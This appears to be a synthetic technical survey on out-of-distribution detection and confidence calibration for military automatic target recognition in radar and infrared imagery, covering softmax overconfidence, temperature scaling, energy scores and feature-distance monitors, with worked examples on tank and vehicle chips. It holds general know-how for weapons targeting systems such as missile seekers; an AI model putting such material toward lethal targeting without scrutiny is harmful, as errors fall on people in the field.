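# Runtime out-of-distribution detection and confidence calibration for automatic target recognition

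## Target recognition models and the monitors attached to them

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that assigns an object in sensor data to a target class, such as a tank, a truck or a type of ship. Some systems only mark a spot in the image for a person to check. Others, such as a missile's seeker in its last phase of flight, act on the label without human review. Most current recognisers are neural networks trained on labelled images. Such a network assigns any object it is shown to one of the classes in its training data and outputs a number that looks like a probability. If the object's type was missing from the training images, or a familiar type appears under new conditions, the label may be wrong even though the number is high.

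Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to identify inputs that do not come from the distribution that produced the training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A monitor is a program that runs alongside the recogniser and uses such methods to decide whether to accept the recogniser's label.

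### One radar chip, from detection to declared class

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes collected along a flight path into an image, by day or night and through cloud. One image can cover a wide area in which vehicles take up very few pixels, so an ATR system first has to find candidates. *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak, Owirka and Netishen, 1993) describes the classic three-stage design, from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. A prescreener compares each pixel with a ring of surrounding ground and keeps those brighter than the local average by a set number of standard deviations. A discriminator measures the texture of each surviving region and rejects trees and other natural clutter. A classifier then compares the remaining regions with stored images of a tank, an armoured personnel carrier and a howitzer. On 5 square kilometres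 of test ground, false alarms fell from about 30 per square kilometre after the first stage to 3 after the second and 0.3 after the third.

Later writers usually group the first two stages as "detection" and call the last one "classification", as *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does. The classifier is now usually a neural network, and its input is a chip, a small image cut out around one candidate object.

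Suppose the chip shows a T72, a Soviet-designed main battle tank. The network's layers turn the pixels into a vector of numbers in the last hidden layer. The space of these vectors is the feature space, and chips that the network treats alike lie close together in it. A final layer turns the vector into logits, one raw score per class. The softmax then exponentiates each logit $z_i$ and divides by the sum over all classes:

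$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and made-up logits of 4 for T72, 2 for BMP2 (an infantry fighting vehicle) and 0 for truck, the softmax gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 after rounding. The system declares "T72" with a softmax confidence of 0.87. The formula has no term for "none of these", so the values sum to one for every chip, even one that shows a bulldozer.

### Where a monitor reads and what it returns

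A monitor can work at several points along this path. Before the network runs, it can compare the image or the viewing geometry with the training set; radar operators know the angle from which they collected an image. In feature space, it can measure how far the new chip lies from the training chips. At the output, it can use the softmax confidence or another function of the logits, the network's raw scores. It can also compare several models, as in a deep ensemble, where engineers train networks from different random starts and combine their outputs.

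Methods that work on a trained network's features or logits usually leave the classifier unchanged and run fast, while ensembles and Bayesian networks generally require changes at the training stage (Lee and Kim, 2024, *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*). Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery*, also leave the classifier unchanged, but they train a second network on the same known classes and multiply the two networks' outputs class by class.

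The monitor returns a score, and somebody has to choose a threshold for it. The system accepts the label if the score falls on one side of the threshold and otherwise abstains, which may mean reporting "unknown" or handing the chip to a person. Cuellar and colleagues leave the threshold to the end user, because a threshold that keeps more known targets also lets through more unknown objects. Another common method is to fix the error rate on familiar data, for example by choosing the threshold that would reject 1% of the training chips.

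The 1993 system already worked this way, counting an object as clutter if its best match with the stored images scored below 0.7. Novak and colleagues set their thresholds so that every uncamouflaged target passed, but they had also built the system on those targets. The rules that removed clutter also removed real vehicles whose appearance had changed. When the team tested the system on targets under radar camouflage, 82% survived the prescreener, 75% the discriminator and 70% the classifier.

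### How radar and infrared images differ from photographs

Researchers developed most OOD methods on photographs, and SAR images differ from photographs in ways that matter to a monitor. Echoes from many small reflectors inside one pixel reinforce or cancel each other, which produces speckle, a grain that covers even a uniform field. A vehicle blocks the beam and casts a radar shadow, which shortens as the radar looks down more steeply. Because the radar positions echoes by distance, the top of a tall object can appear closer to the radar than its base, an effect called layover.

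The largest difference is dependence on viewing angle. A vehicle in a SAR image is mostly a few bright points where surfaces and corners reflect the beam straight back. Zhou and colleagues note that even small changes in azimuth (the direction around the vehicle) or depression angle (how steeply the radar looks down) can change which points dominate. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured this dependence with ATRNet-STAR, a recent Chinese dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types. Networks trained at a single depression angle scored 83 to 89% on held-out chips from the same angle. Across all the training sets tested, each with the same number of chips, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°.

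Infrared images vary for other reasons. A thermal camera records mainly the heat that objects emit, so a vehicle stands out only as far as its temperature differs from the background. *Performance modeling of electro-optical devices for military target acquisition* (2019) sets out a standard engineering model that starts from this difference, reduces it to account for the air between target and camera, and calculates how much detail the camera can resolve across the target's height. The model uses that amount of detail to calculate the probability of recognition. Weather and distance are therefore direct parts of the calculation.

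Time of day can even reverse the relative brightness of water and bare ground in thermal images. *Caltech Aerial RGB-Thermal Dataset in the Wild* (2024) documents this effect, called thermal inversion, in two images of the same stretch of coast.

Distant targets are harder to recognize because they cover few pixels. *YOLOatr* (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector on infrared footage of four vehicle types at 1 to 2.5 km. Its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding and naming objects, was 0.996 on new images from those ranges and 0.377 at 3 km. The footage comes from a US Army database, filmed by day and night at 1 to 5 km and distributed by the US Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC). Most public infrared work on military vehicles uses this database.

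### MSTAR and SAMPLE

Most of the radar evidence rests on two public US data sets. One is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. It holds measured SAR chips of ten vehicle classes, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer, seen from all sides at a resolution of 0.3 m. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) describes the standard operating condition, in which researchers train on 3,671 chips taken at a depression angle of 17° and test on 3,203 taken at 15°. Extended operating conditions increase the difference between training and test angles. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) lists tests at 30° and 45° on three or four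 of the vehicle types. Shaya's network reached 99.1% on the standard split, though the ground around the vehicles contributed to that score.

SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment) pairs measured MSTAR chips with simulated ones. The public part has 1,345 pairs in ten classes, at depression angles of about 14° to 17° and over a limited range of azimuths. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* explains that the dataset's makers matched the computer models to photographs of the actual vehicles, down to doors and small hatches, because the radar's wavelength is only about 3 cm. But the simulated ground is flat and empty, and the simulated vehicles have no dents or dirt. When the makers trained a network only on simulated chips, it lost much of its accuracy on measured ones.

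### Three kinds of shift, with one tank

Field data can depart from training data in three ways, and the T72 can illustrate each.

- Semantic novelty: the object belongs to a class that was absent from training. Engineers train the network on nine vehicle types, leave out the T72, and a T72 drives into view. Every label the network can give is wrong, so abstaining is the only good outcome.
- Covariate shift: the classes are the same, but their images look different because of angle, sensor, weather or background. The training set has T72s at 17°, and the aircraft now looks down at 45°. "T72" is on the list, and the network may or may not still find it.
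- Label shift: the classes look the same, but their relative frequencies differ from those in training. One training chip in ten showed a T72, against one in a thousand in the field. No single chip looks odd, so a monitor that examines chips one at a time has nothing to detect, yet a larger share of the "T72" labels will be false.

Researchers disagree about whether an OOD monitor should cover covariate shift as well as semantic novelty. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) observes that most algorithms and benchmarks deal only with semantic novelty. It cites Ahmed and Courville's argument that this is the right focus because a good classifier ought to cope with covariate shift by itself. It replies that generalising to new conditions is an open problem, which suggests that such classifiers do not exist yet. Shaya's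 angle results suggest the same for radar.

### "Unfamiliar" and "wrong" are separate questions

An operator may want to know whether an input is unfamiliar or whether the model's label is likely to be wrong. Rainey and colleagues, who work at US Navy and Air Force laboratories and a contractor, tested whether a monitor designed to detect unfamiliar inputs can safely be used to detect wrong labels.

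They trained networks on simulated SAMPLE chips with heavy random noise added, then attached a monitor that flags a chip when it lies too far from its nearest training chip in feature space. Four of these networks, which they examined closely, went on to two further sets of chips:

| Chips shown to the four networks | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without the added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
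| Measured, at the same angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |

The monitor raised more alarms on the set where the networks had the lower error rate, so using the alarm rate to predict the error rate would have ranked the two sets in the wrong order.

The flags carried some information about errors. Among the measured chips, all four networks were less accurate on flagged chips than on accepted ones, by roughly 10 to 24 percentage points. But many errors occur on inputs that resemble the training data. On 10,000 chips made the same way as the training chips, one network made 435 errors, and its monitor flagged only about 28 of them. Two similar tanks can be hard to tell apart even in ordinary images, and distance to the training data does not measure that difficulty.

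### Three measures

AUROC is the probability that a random known input scores as more familiar than a random unknown one. If three known chips have familiarity scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two unknown chips have scores of 0.6 and 0.3, there are six pairs of one known and one unknown chip. The known chip scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random guessing gives 50% on average. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of known inputs accepted against the share of unknown inputs accepted as the threshold varies. The same calculation can measure how well a score separates right labels from wrong ones.

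FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) is measured at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of known inputs. It is the share of unknown inputs accepted at that threshold, so lower is better. If a test set has 100 known and 50 unknown chips, the researcher lowers the threshold until 95 of the known chips pass. If 20 of the unknown chips also pass, FPR95 is 40%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far stated confidence is from the hit rate. The researcher sorts the labels into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between mean confidence and the share of correct labels, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

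$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ of the $N$ labels fall into bin $b$. If 60 of 100 labels fall into a bin with a mean confidence of 95% and 51 of them are right, the bin's accuracy is 85%, which differs from its confidence by 10 points. If the other 40 fall into a bin with a mean confidence of 70% and 30 of them are right, that bin's accuracy is 75%, a difference of 5 points. The ECE is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points. Because the ECE is an average over the whole set, it can't be used to identify which labels are wrong.

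### What kinds of evidence exist

Claims about how well monitors work rest on four kinds of evidence. Mathematical proofs, chiefly about prediction sets (lists of candidate classes built to contain the true one at a chosen rate), hold for any network as long as the data meet their assumptions, but they cannot establish that field data do so. Controlled experiments on radar and infrared images deliberately leave out a vehicle type or change an angle, so they can tie a failure to its cause, but only for the unknowns the experimenters chose. That choice can matter a great deal. When Lee and Kim trained a network on five MSTAR classes and treated the other five as unknown, softmax confidence separated the two groups fairly well, but when they swapped the groups, the separation largely broke down. In blind benchmarks, developers have no access to the test objects, so they cannot tune a threshold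 to them. Reports from military trials can show how a complete system performs with real crews, terrain and weather, to the extent that the armed forces publish the results.

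## Why softmax confidence stays high when accuracy falls

Softmax confidence adds the least computation of any monitor because the classifier already produces it, but Lee and Kim's 2024 experiment with swapped MSTAR classes showed that it is unreliable. Confidence can stay high on an object or view missing from the training set for several reasons. Some come from the softmax formula, others from training or the structure of the network, and fixing one often leaves the others in place.

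### Softmax uses only the gaps between logits

Suppose a network gives one chip the logits 6, 2 and 1 and another chip the logits 2, −2 and −3. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the exponential of the largest logit gives

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)} + e^{-(z_1 - z_3)}}$$

On both chips, the first class leads the others by 4 and 5, so both get a confidence of 0.976. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the confidence. But the total evidence for the known classes is far weaker on the second chip, where the highest logit is only 2. An unfamiliar object may well produce lower logits for every class, and softmax discards that information. The energy score keeps it because it is computed from the sum of the exponentials.

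Softmax has no option for "none of these", so the largest of K class probabilities is always at least 1/K. A ten-class network therefore has at least 10% confidence in its label for a vehicle outside its list, when the right figure is zero. Its confidence will usually be much higher than this minimum, which requires all ten logits to be equal. If one logit exceeds each of the other nine by 4, the confidence is 0.86. A bulldozer will be labeled a tank if it looks more like a tank than like anything else on the list, even if the resemblance is slight.

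### Training keeps enlarging the logits

Engineers usually train classifiers by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one training chip is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If the correct class is the first one, the logits 6, 2 and 1 give a loss of 0.025. The network already labels this chip correctly, but if training doubles the weights of the last layer, the logits become 12, 4 and 2, the confidence rises to 0.9996, and the loss falls to 0.0004. No finite logits bring the loss to zero, so when the correct class already has the largest logit, scaling up all the logits always lowers the loss further.

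In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) connected this mechanism to the overconfidence they measured. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an older five-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9 percentage points. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5 points. Late in the training of such a deep network, the loss on test images rose while the error rate on the same images fell from 29% to 27%. An engineer who selects the version with the highest accuracy will therefore often get an overconfident network.

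In these experiments, deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, as were networks trained with a weaker penalty on large weights, though Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown that these factors cause poor calibration. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) add in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that in simpler models, which can be analysed exactly, calibration does not get steadily worse as the number of parameters grows. Overfitting is probably not the whole explanation.

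Training can also limit the growth. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class to slightly below 100%. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses 5% smoothing, which gives a target of 96.7% when there are three classes. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit leads each of the others by about 4.1, and a larger lead increases it.

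### Far from the data, a ReLU network is linear

Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the confidence of such a network tends to 1 along almost every straight line leading away from the origin.

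1. As long as the same units stay switched on, the network only multiplies, adds and shifts its inputs. The space of possible inputs therefore splits into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.
2. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The regions are convex, so the resulting ray cannot leave a region and come back to it later. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray stays in a single one beyond some distance.
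3. In that last region the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where the vector v_k and the number a_k are fixed. Unless classes tie, one class has the steepest slope, and its lead over each of the others grows without limit as α grows.
4. Softmax depends only on these leads. Every term in the denominator except the winner's shrinks towards zero relative to it, so the confidence tends to 1.

The proof requires a network built entirely from piecewise linear parts, such as an ordinary convolutional network with ReLU units. No two classes can have identical slopes v_k within a region, a condition that Hein and colleagues expect practically every normally trained network to meet. The input must also be able to grow without limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1.

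To test whether the effect persists within the permitted pixel range, the team multiplied images of random noise until the networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor ranged from 1.5 to 28 across four training sets. After the team forced the pixels back into the permitted range, the networks still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98% of the images. Limiting pixel values therefore does not remove the problem, although no working sensor is likely to produce such images.

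Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose response fades with distance from stored training examples, assigns nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from its data. Softmax alone therefore does not cause high confidence far from the data; the logits must also keep growing.

### A new object can have familiar features

A network reduces thousands of pixels to a short feature vector, so different images can produce the same vector and therefore the same logits and confidence. Training pushes the known classes apart in feature space, but the loss doesn't depend on whether the features preserve what would distinguish a vehicle absent from the training set. If a network can tell a T72 from a truck by the rough arrangement of a few bright points, the features of a bulldozer with a similar arrangement may fall among those of the T72s. A monitor that measures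 distance in feature space will then miss the bulldozer too, because it lies no further from the training chips than a real T72 does.

Measurements by Hein and colleagues fit this explanation. A network trained on handwritten digits had a mean confidence of 0.99 on new digits, 0.82 on handwritten letters and 0.49 on greyscale photographs. A threshold that accepted 95% of the digits also accepted 37% of the letters but only 0.3% of the photographs.

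The team also retrained its networks to have low confidence on noise. For a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, the retraining lowered confidence on noise from 0.83 to 0.10, the minimum for ten classes. The same network's confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs show other kinds of objects, stayed at 0.76. The retraining therefore didn't help with inputs that resemble the training data. These matter more than noise in target recognition, because an unlisted vehicle looks much more like a listed vehicle than like noise.

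Only measurement can show how often a confident label is wrong on radar or infrared data, because the rate depends on the sensor, the network and the objects in view. The mathematics above does not predict that rate. The softmax formula allows high confidence on a bulldozer without making it likely, and the theorem concerns a limit that a real image chip may never approach. Almost no field measurements are public, apart from a US Air Force account of a model that was confidently wrong.

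### Temperature scaling

The most common correction leaves the network alone and divides all its logits by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With T = 2, the logits 6, 2 and 1 become 3, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence falls from 0.976 to 0.821. Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order, so the chosen class and the accuracy don't change. A very large T brings every probability close to 1/K, and a T close to zero brings the largest one close to 1. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits is guaranteed to preserve the chosen class.

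To find T, an engineer sets aside labelled validation chips, freezes the network and picks the value that makes the true labels most likely. This means minimising the mean cross-entropy over the n validation chips, where y_i is the true class of chip i:

$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{i,y_i}(T)$$

The calculation is easier with β = 1/T, because the derivative then has a simple form:

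$$\frac{dL}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_k p_{ik}\,z_{ik} - z_{i,y_i}\Big)$$

The first term in the brackets is the average logit the true class should have if the stated probabilities are correct, and the second is the average logit it actually has. The two are equal at the best temperature. In an overconfident network the first is larger than the second, so the fit lowers β and raises T. The loss is convex in β, so it has no false minima, and a simple search finds the best temperature in a fraction of a second.

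In a hypothetical validation set, every chip has the logits 6, 2 and 1 in some order. The top-scoring class is correct on 82% of the chips, the second on 11% and the third on 7%. Without temperature scaling, the softmax probabilities imply an average true-class logit of 5.90, but the actual average is 5.21. The two averages approximately agree at a temperature of T = 2.

If a network makes no mistakes on the validation set, temperature scaling pushes every confidence towards 100%, because the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero. This is a risk with radar data. A network that is right 99.1% of the time, as Shaya's was on the standard MSTAR split, has about a 40% chance of making no errors on 100 randomly chosen validation chips. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, so that scaling can never add confidence.

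Temperature scaling works very well on familiar data for such a simple method. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE of their 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5 to 1.3 points. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, they reduced the ECE of two networks from 6.3 and 5.5 points to about 2. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports a similar reduction for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, from 4.5 points to 1.2, where Guo and colleagues had measured a fall from 4.6 to 0.8.

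Lee and Kim (2025) add some radar evidence in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained networks on 10% to 100% of a set of MSTAR chips taken at a depression angle of 15° and tested them on chips from 17° or 30°. Temperature scaling calibrated the networks more consistently than two older methods, which helped little and sometimes made calibration worse. This comparison only ranks the three methods, so temperature scaling may still leave a large calibration error at 30°.

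### Why one temperature cannot serve familiar and unfamiliar data

Guo and colleagues state that their method assumes the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. Suppose the aircraft in the example now looks down more steeply, which breaks this assumption. The gaps between the logits stay at 4 and 5, so the scaled confidence is still 0.82, but only half the labels are right. A temperature of about 6.5 would match confidence to the new hit rate, but the network would then also report 50% on familiar chips, where it is right 82% of the time. The engineer also cannot determine the value 6.5 from validation chips taken at the old angle.

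Temperature scaling can't give the right confidence for a vehicle outside the list, because that confidence should be zero and softmax confidence can't fall below 1/K for K classes. It also can't separate the two chips from the start of this section, because their logit gaps are equal and so their confidences are equal at every temperature.

A system that abstains needs its wrong labels to have lower confidence than its right ones, and temperature scaling does little to achieve this. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compared networks that reject their least confident labels with an ideal classifier that rejects all its wrong labels before any right ones. Scaling greatly reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) but did not bring the networks closer to the ideal. As the test data became less like the training data, the gap from the ideal widened and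 the networks made more errors at high confidence.

Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020) report a more optimistic result using Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with random disturbances inside it and averages the outputs. They mixed foreign images into batches of test images and tracked the mean uncertainty of each batch. Before scaling, the mean uncertainty hardly rose once more than half the images were foreign. After scaling, they report, it allowed robust detection. But a batch average can at best show that the stream of images has changed, not which chip to reject, and a missile seeker may have only one target in view.

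### Calibration measured under increasing shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the standard reference on this question. It tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on corrupted versions of the test photographs. The study applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each, producing 80 shifted test sets per dataset. It also used Criteo, a dataset of 37 million online advertisements where the task is to predict clicks, with some of the category codes randomly replaced.

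Temperature scaling always used clean validation data. The table gives the ECE in percentage points across the shifted test sets.

| Data | Temperature scaling | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | no | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | no | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| ImageNet | yes | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Criteo | no | 4.1 | 9.7 | 13.5 |
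| Criteo | yes | 5.5 | 11.3 | 14.9 |

On photographs, scaling improved calibration at every quartile but left large errors under the stronger corruptions, where a monitor matters most. On Criteo, it made calibration slightly worse. Ensembles did better than scaling on photographs, but no method stayed calibrated as the shift grew.

Ovadia and colleagues also tested unknown classes by mixing DNA sequences from ten known groups of bacteria with sequences from 60 unknown groups. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the labels with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right.

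Their image networks are now old designs, and recent ones behave differently. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer networks with three established ones on ImageNet and found that the newer ones were underconfident on familiar images. ConvNeXt, for example, was right 86% of the time, but its confidence was too low, which gave it an ECE of 9.4 points. Temperature scaling cut this to 1.6.

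Corrupting the images at first improved the calibration of the newer networks, because corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy and these networks had started out underconfident. Temperature scaling corrects that underconfidence beforehand, so it no longer offsets the effect of corruption. For one of these networks, EVA, the ECE at the two strongest levels of corruption was 1.8 and 3.4 points higher with scaling than without it.

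So it is no longer generally true that modern networks are overconfident, but a temperature fitted on clean data still fails under strong shift. It is doubtful that the newer pattern carries over to target recognition. Hekler and colleagues also tested four medical image collections, which have fewer classes and mostly far fewer images than ImageNet. On these, the type of network mattered more than its generation, and convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, old or new. MSTAR, with ten classes and a few thousand chips, looks more like those collections than like ImageNet.

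Artificial blur may also not represent a real change of sensor or place well. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 networks for eight tasks with natural shifts, such as X-ray images from another hospital's scanners. Networks adapted from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. For a single network, the most effective correction was to add a few photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the data used to fit the temperature or a similar adjustment. However, better calibration under shift often meant worse calibration on familiar data, as the example with T = 6.5 would suggest, since a higher temperature lowers confidence on both.

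The closest result to overhead surveillance comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested networks on satellite images. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images left the ECE under medium cloud almost unchanged, at 40.3 points compared with 40.0 without scaling. An error of that size could mean 90% confidence and 50% accuracy. Radar works through cloud, so the finding applies more directly to infrared and visible-light cameras.

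## How out-of-distribution scores are computed

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so chips with logits (6, 2, 1) and (2, −2, −3) get the same softmax probabilities at any temperature. Other OOD scores can distinguish them by using information that softmax discards, which may be the overall level of the logits, the chip's position in feature space, or the image itself.

### Scores from the logits

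The standard baseline is maximum softmax, which accepts a chip if its softmax confidence exceeds a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), but warned that the probability alone is a misleading measure of confidence. *Igeood* (2022) notes that softmax outputs are usually "spiky". If most known and unknown chips score close to 1, a threshold separates them poorly.

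Maximum logit skips the softmax and uses the largest logit directly. The energy score uses all of them:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

Low energy means familiar. The first chip has an energy of about −6.0 and the second about −2.0, although both have a confidence of 0.976. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, explain the difference with a short identity:

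$$\log p_{\max} = E(x) + z_{\max}$$

Familiar chips tend to have a low energy and a high largest logit, so the two terms partly cancel. For these two chips they cancel almost completely. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had a confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 on a house number from SVHN (Street View House Numbers), but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

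Some methods, such as ODIN (Out-of-Distribution Detector for Neural Networks), keep the softmax but divide the logits by a very large temperature T. For small u, the exponential of u is roughly 1 + u, so with K classes and a mean logit of z̄,

$$p_{\max}(T) \approx \frac{1 + z_{\max}/T}{K\,(1 + \bar z/T)} \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar z}{T}\right)$$

K and T are the same for every chip, so the ranking depends only on the largest logit minus the mean logit. At T = 1 the runner-up dominates the result, whereas at a high temperature every class counts equally. Four made-up chips show how the scores differ:

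| Logits | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Energy | Largest minus mean logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1 | 0.976 | 6 | −6.02 | 3.00 |
| 2, −2, −3 | 0.976 | 2 | −2.02 | 3.00 |
| 6, 3, −2 | 0.952 | 6 | −6.05 | 3.67 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 0.333 | 6 | −7.10 | 0.00 |

The high temperature moves the third chip ahead of the first but doesn't separate the first from the second. Maximum logit and energy do separate them. These two scores nearly agree when the network is confident, because they differ only by the logarithm of the confidence. The last chip matches three classes equally well, so its label is a guess among them. It also has the lowest energy in the table, so an energy monitor would accept it and rank it as the most familiar chip.

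These scores require only the trained network and some familiar chips to set the threshold. On CIFAR-10, with six other image collections as unknowns, Liu and colleagues found that the energy score cut the average FPR95 (the share of unknowns accepted when 95% of known images pass) from 51% to 33%. AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9% on average and fell on two of the six collections, Textures and SVHN, so most of the benefit came at the FPR95 threshold.

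Liu and colleagues also argue that energy is theoretically aligned with the density of the training data, because training lowers the energy of training images. This argument is weaker than it sounds because the cross-entropy loss does not fix the energy of any image. Adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax, so the loss stays the same. On a correctly classified chip, a training step raises the correct logit and lowers the others by the same total, which reduces the energy. But the same training can also lower the energy of a bulldozer, and the loss does not penalize this. If a bulldozer's features match a T72's, no score in the table can tell them apart.

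### Distances in feature space

Feature scores look one layer earlier, at the feature vector. The Mahalanobis distance treats the training features of each class as a Gaussian cloud. The engineer computes a mean μ_c for each class and, usually, one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. A new chip with feature vector h then has the score

$$M(x) = \min_c\,(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

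The covariance matrix gives more weight to distance from the mean in directions where the features of known chips vary little. If the T72 features have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a chip 2 units from the mean scores 1 if it is displaced in the first direction and 16 if in the second.

The method stores only the class means and one matrix, but it assumes the features are Gaussian. That assumption is doubtful for radar because a tank's bright points change with azimuth. If the tank's front and side views form two separate clusters, the class mean lies in the gap between them, and an unknown object at that mean gets a perfect in-distribution score.

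A Gaussian mixture can give each cluster its own mean μ_m, covariance Σ_m and weight π_m:

$$S(x) = -\log \sum_m \pi_m\, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_m, \Sigma_m)$$

A score that uses full covariance matrices doesn't need class labels, but it needs many training chips. Rainey and colleagues' networks produce 256 features, so each full covariance matrix contains 32,896 separate numbers. The networks were trained on 806 simulated chips in ten classes, or about 80 per class. A matrix estimated from 80 vectors in 256 dimensions has no inverse, so the score can't be computed without a simpler matrix or an artificial correction.

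Deep k-nearest neighbours drops the assumption about shape and compares each new chip with the stored training chips. Rainey and colleagues used it in this form, which they took from Sun and colleagues:

1. Pass the n training chips through the network and divide each feature vector by its length, so that every vector has length 1.
2. Find the distance from each vector to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training set.
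3. Sort these n distances in ascending order and choose a tolerated false-alarm rate α. The threshold is the distance at position (1 − α)n, rounded down. With 10,000 chips and α = 0.01, it is the 9,900th.
4. Scale the new chip's feature vector in the same way and measure the distance to its k-th nearest training vector. Flag the chip if this distance exceeds the threshold.

With k = 1, the monitors of four networks flagged 1.3 to 1.6% of new chips made the same way as the training chips, instead of the intended 1%. They also flagged every greyscale photograph of a household object and every image of pure noise. Those images are easy to detect, so flagging them is little evidence of how the monitors would handle an unlisted vehicle.

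With k = 1, a single odd training chip can make inputs near it look familiar, but with k = 100, a view that occurs only 50 times in the training set looks foreign. In one of the four networks, the share of measured SAR chips flagged fell from 30% at k = 1 to 18% at k = 100, a change that Rainey and colleagues did not consider significant. The method must also store every training vector. Storing 10,000 vectors of 256 four-byte numbers takes only about 10 MB, but the search slows down as the set grows.

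Step 3 controls only false alarms on familiar chips. Lee and Kim point out that the best threshold between known and unknown targets shifts with the number and type of unknown classes, which nobody knows in advance on a battlefield. To address this for radar, they subtract pairs of feature vectors, within a class and between classes, and examine how the differences are distributed instead of using the vectors themselves. If two chips have similar backgrounds, the subtraction removes part of the background's contribution. It can't remove random noise, such as thermal noise in the receiver, because that noise differs from chip to chip.

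### Why the length of the feature vector matters

Dividing a feature vector by its length keeps its direction and sets its length to 1, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). The distance between two normalised vectors depends only on the angle between them. For example, the distance is 1 when the angle is 60°.

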